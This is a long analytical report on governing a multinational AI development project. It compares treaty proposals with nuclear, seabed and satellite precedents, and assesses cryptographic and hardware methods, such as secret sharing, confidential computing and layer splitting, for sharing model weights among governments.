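Deployment is the vaguest part of most of these plans. Belfield gives it more thought than most and describes two ways for the partnership to share a finished model. It could keep the weights and let people in member countries use the model over the internet, keeping control of who had access. It could also send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which could adapt the model to local needs.

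Belfield compares the second method to an enrichment plant that supplies uranium to power stations under the IAEA's supervision. The comparison is imperfect because a power station uses up its fuel, whereas a licensed company could copy the weights and use them indefinitely. Belfield therefore wants the agency to watch licensed companies for copying and dangerous modifications. The agency would have to watch more sites as more countries received the weights, and a single undetected copy could defeat the arrangement.

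### Accusing a member

If a member state hosted an illegal training run and denied it, each of the other members under the original MAGIC plan would have to decide whether to believe the denial and whether to restrict its exports. In Miotti and Wasil's version, MAGIC could set the limit, decide that the run had broken it and have the run stopped. Under Belfield's plan, the agency would investigate and the exporting countries would withhold new chips. That would divide the work better, but the accused country could continue the run with the chips it already had.

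MIRI's procedure for this situation, described in its *Summary* of the agreement, would give the accused state five days to respond to an inquiry. The Executive Council could then arbitrate. If the Council confirmed a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Any signatory with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could also act on its own. It could begin with trade restrictions or visa bans and, as a last resort, launch a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility. The Council would review whether such an attack had been necessary and proportionate.

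MIRI calls the Council a neutral arbitrator. That is plausible in a dispute between two smaller countries, but much less so when the accused is the United States or China. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's unanimous approval, and the draft article on inspections makes no exception for an accused Council member. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of a data centre on its own territory.

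Scher and colleagues rely on rivalry between the United States and China to make up for this. Each country would run its own intelligence operations, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run in writing, on site. Each government would have the personal motive Madison looked for, because each would badly want to catch the other cheating. That motive would disappear if they decided to break the rules together, and unless the Council had added members by then, no other country would have a vote on it.

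"Intelsat for AGI" has a similar weakness. Enforcement is a major decision, so it would need more votes than all the members except the United States have together. The United States could therefore block any ruling against itself, and the other founding members would have to rely on their kill switches and their shares of the weights.

### The position in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Independent overseers could carry out the inspections that several of these plans leave to the developer or its members. Governments would still have to agree on who appoints the overseers and what happens when they find a violation.

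A year is very short for designs this ambitious. Belfield expects building the four institutions could take years or decades. MIRI proposes that the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracks the AI chips and research in its own territory. They would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about major training runs before negotiating binding limits. Any framework that countries agree by November 2027 will probably look more like these first steps than any complete design.

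## What earlier divided authorities show

No government has tried any of these plans, but governments have often had to decide who should develop a valuable or dangerous technology, who may use it and who polices it. Six cases come close to a joint AI project, four involving nuclear technology, one seabed mining and one satellites. They are too few and too varied to show how an AI organisation would behave, and one never got beyond negotiation. But they help test the argument for division, which assumes that an organisation needs all three functions to govern, that it cannot build or seize one it lacks, and that the other organisations will notice an attempt in time and refuse to help.

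### One authority for the atom

In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants how the world could control nuclear energy. The group, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported to a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, so historians usually call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed almost the opposite of dividing authority by function. A single Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and large reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. It would also license and inspect the safer work left to individual countries, such as small research reactors.

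The consultants started with the idea of an authority that would only inspect, but gave it up. Peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want the job, because the motive it offered was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people trying to deceive them, and could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

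Making the Authority responsible for both development and inspection was meant to solve both problems. The inspectors would be practicing scientists who knew the newest methods. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or build a large reactor, anyone else who did either would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

Barnard and colleagues worried about concentrating so much power and wanted to leave as much work as possible in national hands. They suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the Authority as congressional committees oversee American agencies, and that an international court might decide whether the Authority could enter a suspected site.

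The main protection against seizure was geographical. No guard force could hold a plant against the country around it, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs. If five countries each hosted a fifth of the capacity, a country that seized its share would face rivals with four times as much. A country that hosted half, as the United States would host half the computing power under Forethought's plan, would match all the others combined. Even a perfect balance would only keep the first country to break the agreement from being the only one with bombs. It would not prevent an arms race, because the others would respond by seizing their own plants.

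Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, kept the Authority but added punishment. In his speech, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He estimated that a country might make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

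The Soviet counter-proposal came closer to dividing the work. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), it would have banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy them within three months. One UN committee would have organised the exchange of scientific information and another would have checked compliance. Both would have been under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

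Governments adopted neither plan. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the Soviet Union's power to veto the plan in the Security Council ended the plan's prospects. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and probably never meant to give it up.

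Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems would have made the negotiations fail. The first stage of Baruch's plan included a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States kept its bombs, so the Americans could have learned what they wanted and then withdrawn. More fundamentally, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed to the Soviet Union a threat to its security.

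The Authority was never created, so the consultants' reasoning is more useful than the plan's outcome. Their reasoning weakens the premise that other organisations will notice problems in time, because a body kept out of development may not know what to look for. This risk is serious for AI, where methods can change within months. A project could reduce it by letting inspectors do research and run the newest models, without giving them control of the largest data centres.

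A technical mistake by the consultants also shows how hard it is to write such limits into a treaty. They believed the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs without difficult further processing, and so let countries use it fairly freely. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is not technically possible. The consultants did expect the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. But that would have let the Authority enlarge its own monopoly, as MAGIC could by lowering its training limit.

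### Inspection in Vienna and sanctions in New York

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has far less power than Baruch's Authority would have had. It inspects countries' nuclear material but does not own their plants. Its 35-member board can report a country to the Security Council if it finds that the country has broken its inspection agreement. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

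In Iran's case, this arrangement worked for a time, at least as a way to apply pressure. The board reported Iran to the Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 agreement between Iran and six other countries suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

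The negotiators of that agreement found a way around the veto. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite Russian and Chinese objections.

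But by then most inspections had stopped. The IAEA's board had formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, as Geo News reported in *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years* (2026). The United States joined the attack. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, complaining that the agency had failed to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

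Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the agency puts the uranium it can no longer verify at 440.9 kilograms, enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against. The vote came 15 months after the board's finding, longer than the 12 months Baruch thought a country would need to turn a seized plant into a bomb. The Council met on 27 October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

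In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Iran faced military threats, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Grossi told the board the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

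The case supports the premise that an organisation with only one function cannot govern. The IAEA cannot enter a building if the Iranian government refuses, and it has no power over how Iran runs its economy. But the same division stops the system from acting against a real violation when a permanent member of the Security Council protects the accused. The argument for division depends on each organisation being willing to refuse, and here the countries able to refuse may be protecting a partner.

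Deadlock did not prevent the use of force either. Israel and the United States attacked on their own authority, and the inspectors lost access. The timing does not prove that the board's finding led to the attack, but a country could reasonably fear that inspectors' reports will help its enemies choose targets. MIRI's draft agreement could create the same fear, because it would let signatories attack an illegal AI facility as a last resort.

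The snapback procedure is more encouraging because it made sanctions the default, so a veto helped to restore them. A data centre that shuts down unless members renew their approval would use the same idea. But the procedure did not bring the inspectors back, because restoring sanctions could not give them access to the sites.

### Promotion and regulation in one agency

The US Atomic Energy Commission combined all three functions within one country. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the nuclear weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the commission responsible for encouraging nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The same five commissioners therefore funded reactor development, decided who could operate reactors and enforced the safety rules.

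The commissioners of the US Atomic Energy Commission knew that promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating it. In 1961 they moved regulation from the general manager to a separate director, but both officials still answered to the commissioners. The safety regulators also depended for much of their research on the division that developed reactors, which gave priority to a new type, the breeder reactor, over the safety of ordinary ones.

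This became a public problem in the early 1970s. Regulators were unsure whether emergency cooling systems would keep a reactor's core from melting after a large pipe broke. In small-scale tests, much of the emergency water failed to reach the model core. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, critics showed that some engineers in the commission's own laboratories doubted its assumptions. A federal court had already ruled in 1971 that the commission's environmental reviews did not meet the law.

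The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors, while a separate energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over weapons and reactor development. The government made the change partly because the old commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and partly because, after the oil embargo of 1973, it wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy.

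The new regulator had its own commissioners, budget and research office, so it no longer had to ask reactor developers to pay for studies that might embarrass them. But it took on most of the old regulatory staff. After a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new agency. Separation gave regulators more power to refuse but did not reliably make them willing to use it, so the case only partly supports the premise that independent organisations will resist each other.

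The split also left out the government's own weapons plants. The energy agencies largely continued to regulate these plants themselves, and some plants, such as Hanford in Washington State, were badly contaminated. In 1988 Congress set up an outside board to oversee their safety, but it could only make recommendations. A joint AI project could repeat this mistake if its inspectors checked publicly released models but left the developer to supervise its most powerful internal systems.

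### The seabed regulator and its mining arm

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority to control mining in the seabed beyond national waters. The Authority would make the rules, award contracts and inspect the mines. It would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

The convention gave the Enterprise large advantages. A company that wanted a contract had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep one half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Because the Authority chose which half to keep, the applicant had a reason to make the two equally valuable. Contractors might also have to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and member states would finance its first mine. The Authority would therefore have run a subsidised competitor to the companies it licensed.

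The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify. These were the countries with the money and technology for seabed mining, so the others had little choice but to negotiate. A 1994 agreement removed most of the Enterprise's privileges. The Enterprise would have to follow the same rules as other contractors and begin through joint ventures. States no longer had to pay for its first mine, and companies no longer had to sell the Enterprise their technology. The Authority's secretariat would do the Enterprise's preparatory work until the council let it operate independently. The agreement also made it easier for groups of countries, such as the largest consumers of the metals, to block the council's decisions.

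Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still did not. As of 2025, the Enterprise had never run a mine, and no company was mining commercially under the Authority's rules.

The 1994 agreement shows that countries can restrain an organisation that both regulates and competes, if they act before it has built anything. It also supports the premise that an organisation may be unable to build a function it lacks, since the Authority had neither the ships nor the money to start mining without help. But the evidence is weak, because metal prices had fallen and nobody else was mining either. The member countries never had to restrain a profitable company with staff, customers and political allies. An AI developer would probably have all of these within a few years, so its member countries would do well to settle the limits on it before it produces its first frontier model.

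The International Seabed Authority has also struggled to bind countries outside it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under US law, bypassing the Authority. A capable country that stayed out of an AI project could license frontier training itself, unless the members controlled something it needed, such as chips.

### Shared enrichment and guarded centrifuges

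In the Treaty of Almelo (1970), Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together using gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter uranium atoms needed for fuel or bombs from the heavier ones. Their company, Urenco, has plants in all three countries and in the United States. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies own the rest. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the work and must decide unanimously, so each government can block a transfer of technology to another country.

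Urenco later separated making centrifuges from using them. In 2003 it moved the technology into another company, which it has owned equally with the French nuclear industry since 2006. The enrichment plants in France and the United States receive their centrifuges under "black box" conditions, meaning that the operators can run the machines but have no access to the designs or to the knowledge needed to make them. A host country that seized such a plant would have working centrifuges but would find it hard to replace them or build more.

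The partnership has lasted for more than half a century, and none of its members is known to have used it to make a bomb. This is some evidence that countries can share a dangerous capability while each keeps a veto. But the test has been fairly easy, because nobody has tried the black-box arrangement on a host country that badly wanted its first bomb. Britain already had nuclear weapons when the partnership began, as did the United States and France when they received their centrifuges. The Netherlands and West Germany had American protection. International inspectors also watched the plants.

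Urenco's worst failure was a leak to an outsider. From 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the project, where he saw secret centrifuge documents and helped translate some of them. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and details of suppliers, and helped lead its programme to enrich uranium for bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's first centrifuges were based on the designs he took, so part of the IAEA's problem in Iran began inside a shared project that was meant to be secure.

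The theft happened long before Urenco set up the separate technology company, so it does not show that black boxes fail. But it weakens the premise that an excluded party cannot build what it lacks. The three governments could veto each other's official transfers, yet this did not stop a subcontractor's employee from stealing the designs. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years to make and run enough centrifuges.

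### The manager of Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", began in 1964 as a partnership to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Under its interim agreement, members owned shares based on how much they expected to use the system. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. Comsat held 61 per cent at first and also managed the system, planning the satellites, awarding the contracts and running the operations.

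Members voted according to their shares. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, or 73.5 per cent at the start. Comsat held 61 per cent, so it could block any important decision but could not pass one without partners. The western European members held 30.5 per cent, so they could also block a decision by voting together, since Comsat could then gather at most 69.5 per cent.

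This let the Europeans block decisions, but not make them or control the manager's daily work. They complained that Comsat could not serve every member fairly while also serving its American shareholders and US policy, and they resented how much of the work went to American manufacturers. The interim agreement had promised a conference on a permanent arrangement. The definitive agreement, negotiated from 1969 to 1971, took effect in February 1973. It capped any one member's vote at 40 per cent and created an executive answerable to all the members. Comsat stayed on as a contractor for six years, then lost the manager's role.

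Intelsat is therefore an example of a dominant member giving up control after a temporary period, as MacAskill hopes the United States would do. But Comsat had a strong reason to compromise. An international telephone call needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the stations and telephone networks outside the United States. Comsat could not take the satellites and run a worldwide service alone. It needed willing partners every day, so its case supports the premise that an organisation may be unable to seize what it lacks.

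The United States also had power over the western European members because they still needed American rockets to launch large communications satellites. When France and West Germany built two such satellites, called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch them only if they were not used commercially, which protected Intelsat from competition. This condition worked for a while, but it also strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Withholding a capability can restrain others for several years while giving them a strong reason to build it themselves.

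### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is that model weights can be copied. Barnard and colleagues could spread uranium plants among countries because a plant stays where it is, and a country that seizes one does not gain the others. If five countries each held a full copy of the weights, a thief would need to succeed in only one of them. If each site independently had a 5 per cent chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. Spreading the weights would protect the members from each other but make a leak to outsiders much more likely.

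A theft like Khan's would also be much worse if the thief took model weights. Khan stole instructions that Pakistan needed years to put to use, but someone who stole weights would have the finished product.

Compute is much more like a uranium plant, because large data centres take time to build, use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. Countries could spread them so that no host had most of the capacity, which would limit how many copies of a model any one host could run after a seizure. But a finished model needs so little computation to run that a host with a small share of the chips might still do a lot of damage.

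Baruch worried that 12 months was too short for the United Nations to respond to a seized nuclear plant. A country that seized a data centre with usable weights inside might be able to use the model the same day. No court, council or board in these six cases acted nearly that fast, so the protection would have to be in place before the seizure.

The black-box centrifuge is probably the most useful technical precedent. People already use AI models over the internet without receiving the weights, and secure chips might let a country host a model without being able to read or copy it. It is unclear whether a host with physical possession of the chips, skilled engineers and plenty of time could break in.

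Intelsat's members had leverage because the system could not work without them. The members of a joint AI project would have to create that dependence deliberately, for example by splitting the model's weights among themselves.

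## Splitting model weights among members

Under MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, each of the nine founding members would hold a part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought wants this as a guard because the United States might take full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI. The plan includes the measure only "if technically feasible". Storing weights this way is easy, and cryptographers have known how since 1979, but running the model without giving someone a complete copy is much harder. The evidence on running it this way comes from cryptography, speed tests on commercial chips and experiments with small models.

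### Sharing a key

A footnote to the Forethought plan suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine governments that also required six members to open the cabinet would need 126 padlocks and 56 keys each.

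Shamir replaced the padlocks with geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but one point does not. Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that numbers wrap around after 10, much as hours do on a clock, so 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. It then hands out three shares:

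- Member 1 gets f(1) = 8.
- Member 2 gets f(2) = 11, which becomes 0.
- Member 3 gets f(3) = 14, which becomes 3.

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, which nobody receives. Members 1 and 3 can work it out together. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line goes from 8 to 3, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. A change of 6 over two steps means the slope is 3, so the secret is 8 − 3 = 5.

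On its own, Member 1 knows only that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 7, the slope would be 1. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the computer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. More computing power would not help Member 1, because its share alone contains no information about the secret.

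The rule for nine founders is a 6-of-9 threshold, meaning that any six can act together and any five cannot. It needs a curve with five random coefficients in place of one:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret, and the founders receive f(1) to f(9). Any six of these points determine the curve and therefore s, but five fit every possible secret equally well. Any four founders can therefore block decryption by withholding their shares, and the secret survives if three founders lose theirs.

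The founders would probably encrypt the weights with a short key and split only the key, using a very large prime number instead of 11. This is simpler than splitting the weights themselves, because each share is as long as the secret, so nine shares of a two-terabyte model would take up 18 terabytes. Every founder could then store the whole encrypted file, which would be useless without six shares of the key.

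Shamir also showed how to replace the shares without changing the secret. A new line, 5 + 7x, gives the three members new shares of 1, 8 and 4. A spy who combined Member 1's old share, 8, with Member 3's new one, 4, would get 10 instead of the secret, 5. If the founders replaced their shares every week, a spy would have to steal six shares in the same week.

### The decryption problem

Shamir's example is a company that wants three executives to approve every cheque. Each executive has a card with a share of the company's signing key. A device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key, so each approval produces only one signature.

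A model's weights must stay in the chips' memory for as long as the model runs, which may be months. Asad and Grunseid explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that whoever operates the machine or has physical access to it can normally read the weights there. Suppose six founders agree to run a model for medical research in an American data centre. An operator could copy the decrypted weights and later use them for anything. The founders could not stop this by withdrawing their consent, because the operator would no longer need the key.

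Training is an even bigger problem. The weights change at every step of a training run, so the chips hold an up-to-date, readable copy throughout. When a run first produced AGI, which is when MacAskill fears a seizure, nobody would yet have encrypted the weights. If the run took place in the United States, secret sharing would not stop the seizure it was meant to prevent.

Secret sharing is still useful for a model that nobody is running. If the project trained a model and judged it too dangerous to use, the founders could split the weights into shares so that recovering them required six founders to agree. They would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy from the training run. To protect a running model, they would need to compute on the shares, use chips that hide the weights from the chips' operator, or run each part of the model in a different country.

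### Computing on shares

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate with secret numbers while each holds only shares of them. Suppose a second secret, 4, is split using the line 4 + 2x, so the three members hold 6, 8 and 10. Each member privately adds its new share to its share of the first secret, 5. The totals, modulo 11, are 3, 8 and 2. From any two of these totals, the members can calculate the sum of the secrets, 9, without learning either secret.

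Multiplication takes more work because multiplying two lines gives a curve that two points no longer determine, so the members have to exchange messages to turn it back into a line. A large language model needs billions of multiplications for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. It also needs operations that are neither additions nor multiplications, and these usually take the most messages.

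A related technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers it cannot read. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) notes that several parties could share the decryption key and so keep control over how the model is used. Under a 6-of-9 rule, six of the nine founders would have to help decrypt each answer, so a host that ran the model alone could not read its answers.

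According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to secure AI services, these cryptographic methods offer the strongest guarantees of any it covers. They are also extremely slow. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems that use them. The largest conventional model that anyone had run with full protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters (weights) in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024. It has not grown since, while the largest ordinary models have passed a trillion. Das and colleagues projected how long bigger models would take to produce a single token:

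| Method | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a trusted helper | about 2 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| Three parties computing on shares | about 27 minutes | about 2.6 hours |
| Two parties combining shares and encryption | about 2.3 hours | about 13 hours |
| Encrypted numbers, 32 requests at once | about 7.6 minutes | about 44 minutes |
| Encrypted numbers, one request | about 4 hours | about 23 hours |

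An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds per token. Even with the fastest method in the table, the same model would take about two minutes per token, or about 16 hours for a 500-token answer. This excludes the preparation, in which the trusted helper has to supply about 1.4 terabytes of key material. A joint project would first have to find a helper that all its members trusted.

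The existing systems are too slow for anyone to use a frontier model for ordinary work, let alone train one. They are also a poor match for nine governments that distrust each other. Most involve two or three parties, and some of the faster ones depend on a quick local network and would slow down severely over long distances. The security arguments for 55 of the 62 systems hold only if every party follows the agreed steps, though parties may try to learn what they can along the way. A government that had decided to break the treaty would have little reason to follow those steps.

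### Chips that hide the weights

Confidential computing protects the weights with hardware instead of mathematics. The chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Before receiving the key, the chip sends a signed statement identifying the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The founders could refuse to release their shares unless the statement showed that the chip had loaded software that answers requests but never exports the weights.

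The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has built a small demonstration with the startup Mithril Security. In the scenario the institute describes, the owner of a valuable model lends it to a borrower, who runs the model on their own machines without direct access to the weights. This is close to Urenco's black-box arrangement for centrifuges.

The protection reduces speed only slightly. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, tested eight Nvidia B200 chips in one machine. When well configured, confidential mode reduced the rate at which models answered requests by about 1 to 3 per cent and slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent. On Nvidia's older H100 chips, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports losses of 4 to 8 per cent, while *Benchmarking Confidential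 GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5 to 20.2 per cent for one chip handling many requests at once. All these losses are much smaller than those from the cryptographic methods, which are at least a thousand times slower than normal.

It is much less certain that the protection would hold against a government. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and measured only its overhead. They also ran their test within a single machine, and they expect traffic between machines, which frontier training needs, to be harder to protect efficiently. Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier protected processors, sometimes by tampering with the machine itself, which a government hosting a data centre could also do.

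Attestation also depends on the manufacturer, whose digital signature is used to authenticate the chip. In Asad and Grunseid's machine, the manufacturers are Intel and Nvidia, both American. If the US government forced one of them to help forge an attestation, the other founders might release their key shares to a machine that copied the weights. Aarne and Petrie similarly worried that one bloc might plant flaws in another bloc's chips. Confidential computing would therefore protect the founders better against the Netherlands or Japan than against the United States, the country MacAskill is most concerned about in his plan.

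### One part of the model in each country

Martic and colleagues at DeepMind proposed giving each party a part of the model. A model consists of layers, each processing the numbers from the one before. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs her layer on an input and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the information Alice needs to adjust her weights. Neither can run or train the model without the other, so each can withdraw consent at any time.

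Splitting the weights adds little computation, but members have to send intermediate results to one another. If a model passed through nine countries and each hop took 50 milliseconds, transit would add 0.45 seconds to each token and nearly four minutes to a 500-token answer. That is slow for a conversation but acceptable for much other work, because the sites can process other requests while they wait. It is also thousands of times faster than most of the cryptographic methods.

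New methods that need less communication are making it easier to spread one training run over several clusters of chips, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan describe. Most of these methods would not help split the weights among members, because they put a full copy of the model at every site. Pluralis Research, a company that develops ways to train models over the internet, has instead split the layers of a 7.5-billion-parameter model among participants, as Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues report in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026).

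The main weakness is that part of a model is far more useful to a thief than a share of a secret. Someone who holds most of the layers can replace the missing ones with random numbers and retrain. Martic and colleagues called this model completion. They measured its difficulty as the least retraining needed to restore the model's performance, divided by the amount of original training. A result of 0 means the missing part can be replaced without retraining, and 1 means replacing it takes as much training as starting again.

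Researchers tested how hard it would be for a thief to complete a model with missing parameters by resetting a layer in image-recognition and game-playing systems and retraining. The number of missing parameters made little difference, while the type and position of the layer mattered more. The game-playing systems were harder to complete because the thief lacked the experience that the fully trained system would have generated. These were small systems from 2018, and a thief might find a more efficient method than the few the researchers tried.

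Splitting by layers also gives every founder a veto, since the model needs all its layers. The founders could try to restore the 6-of-9 rule by giving copies of each part to several countries, but they would face the same problem as in Shamir's padlock puzzle. They would need 126 parts, each held by four founders. A single founder would hold 56 parts, or 44 per cent of the model, and any five together would hold all but one part. Those five would probably have to retrain less than 1 per cent of the model, whereas under secret sharing they would know nothing about the key.

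### Parts that stop fitting together

Pluralis Research wants strangers to train models together and share the income, which would not work if a participant could leave with a complete copy. Even if each participant held only one part of the model at a time, someone could collect every part by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. In May 2026, Long and colleagues published a method that keeps changing the parts so that those from different times do not fit together.

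As a simplified example with single numbers, suppose one part of the model ends by multiplying by 4 and the next begins by multiplying by 3, so together they multiply by 12. The system picks a random factor, say 2, and changes the two steps to 8 and 1.5. Later it picks 5 and changes them to 40 and 0.3. The two parts together still multiply by 12 after each change. But someone who combined the old 8 with the new 0.3 would multiply by 2.4, and the model would produce nonsense.

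In the real system, the factor is a matrix, a large table of random numbers, and the neighbouring part receives its inverse, which cancels it out. Both participants then discard the matrix. Someone who held neighbouring parts at different times would need every change made in between to fit them together. New participants must wait before joining so that nobody can see two consecutive versions. In most language models, shortcuts carry numbers around each layer, which ties every part to the changes on both sides of it. A thief would therefore need all the parts from almost the same moment.

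Long and colleagues tested this on two language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. After 10,000 changes, both models predicted text almost exactly as well as before, as long as the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights to stop rounding errors from building up. Changing the Llama model every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to its response time and about 10 per cent to its memory use. In separate tests on GPT-2, an older family of small models, the changes added 1.6 per cent to training time. The changes work with only some training methods, and they don't work with Adam, one of the most common.

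The researchers also tried to repair a Llama model assembled from mismatched parts. Before retraining, it predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Retraining it to roughly the original's level took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch, and reaching a stricter target took about 80 per cent.

These results are encouraging but limited. Long and colleagues mismatched the parts at every layer, while a model split among nine countries would have only eight boundaries, which might be easier to repair. They also simulated the whole system on one machine rather than testing it over a real network. Their method has a safety drawback too, because nobody can examine the complete weights. A joint project's inspectors would need the cooperation of every country that held a part.

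### When one country has half the machines

Long and colleagues assume that any attacker controls only a tiny share of the machines, and acknowledge that security weakens if many participants are dishonest. MacAskill's plan would put half the project's compute on American soil. Suppose the system assigns parts to machines at random. If an attacker controls a share p of the machines, and the system keeps R copies of each of S parts, the chance that the attacker holds every part at a given moment is about:

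(1 − (1 − p)^R)^S

With nine parts and three copies of each, an attacker with 1 per cent of the machines has about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of holding a complete set. An attacker with half the machines has about a 30 per cent chance. The changing matrices would not help, because the captured parts would all come from the same moment and fit together. If the system randomly reassigned the parts four more times, the second attacker's chance of getting at least one complete set would rise to about 83 per cent.

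A joint project could avoid this by giving each country a fixed part of the model. But if the United States had half the chips and ran one of nine equal parts, most of its chips would sit idle. To use them all, it would have to run about half the layers. It could not run the whole model alone, but it would have half the weights and many chips it could use to replace the missing weights.

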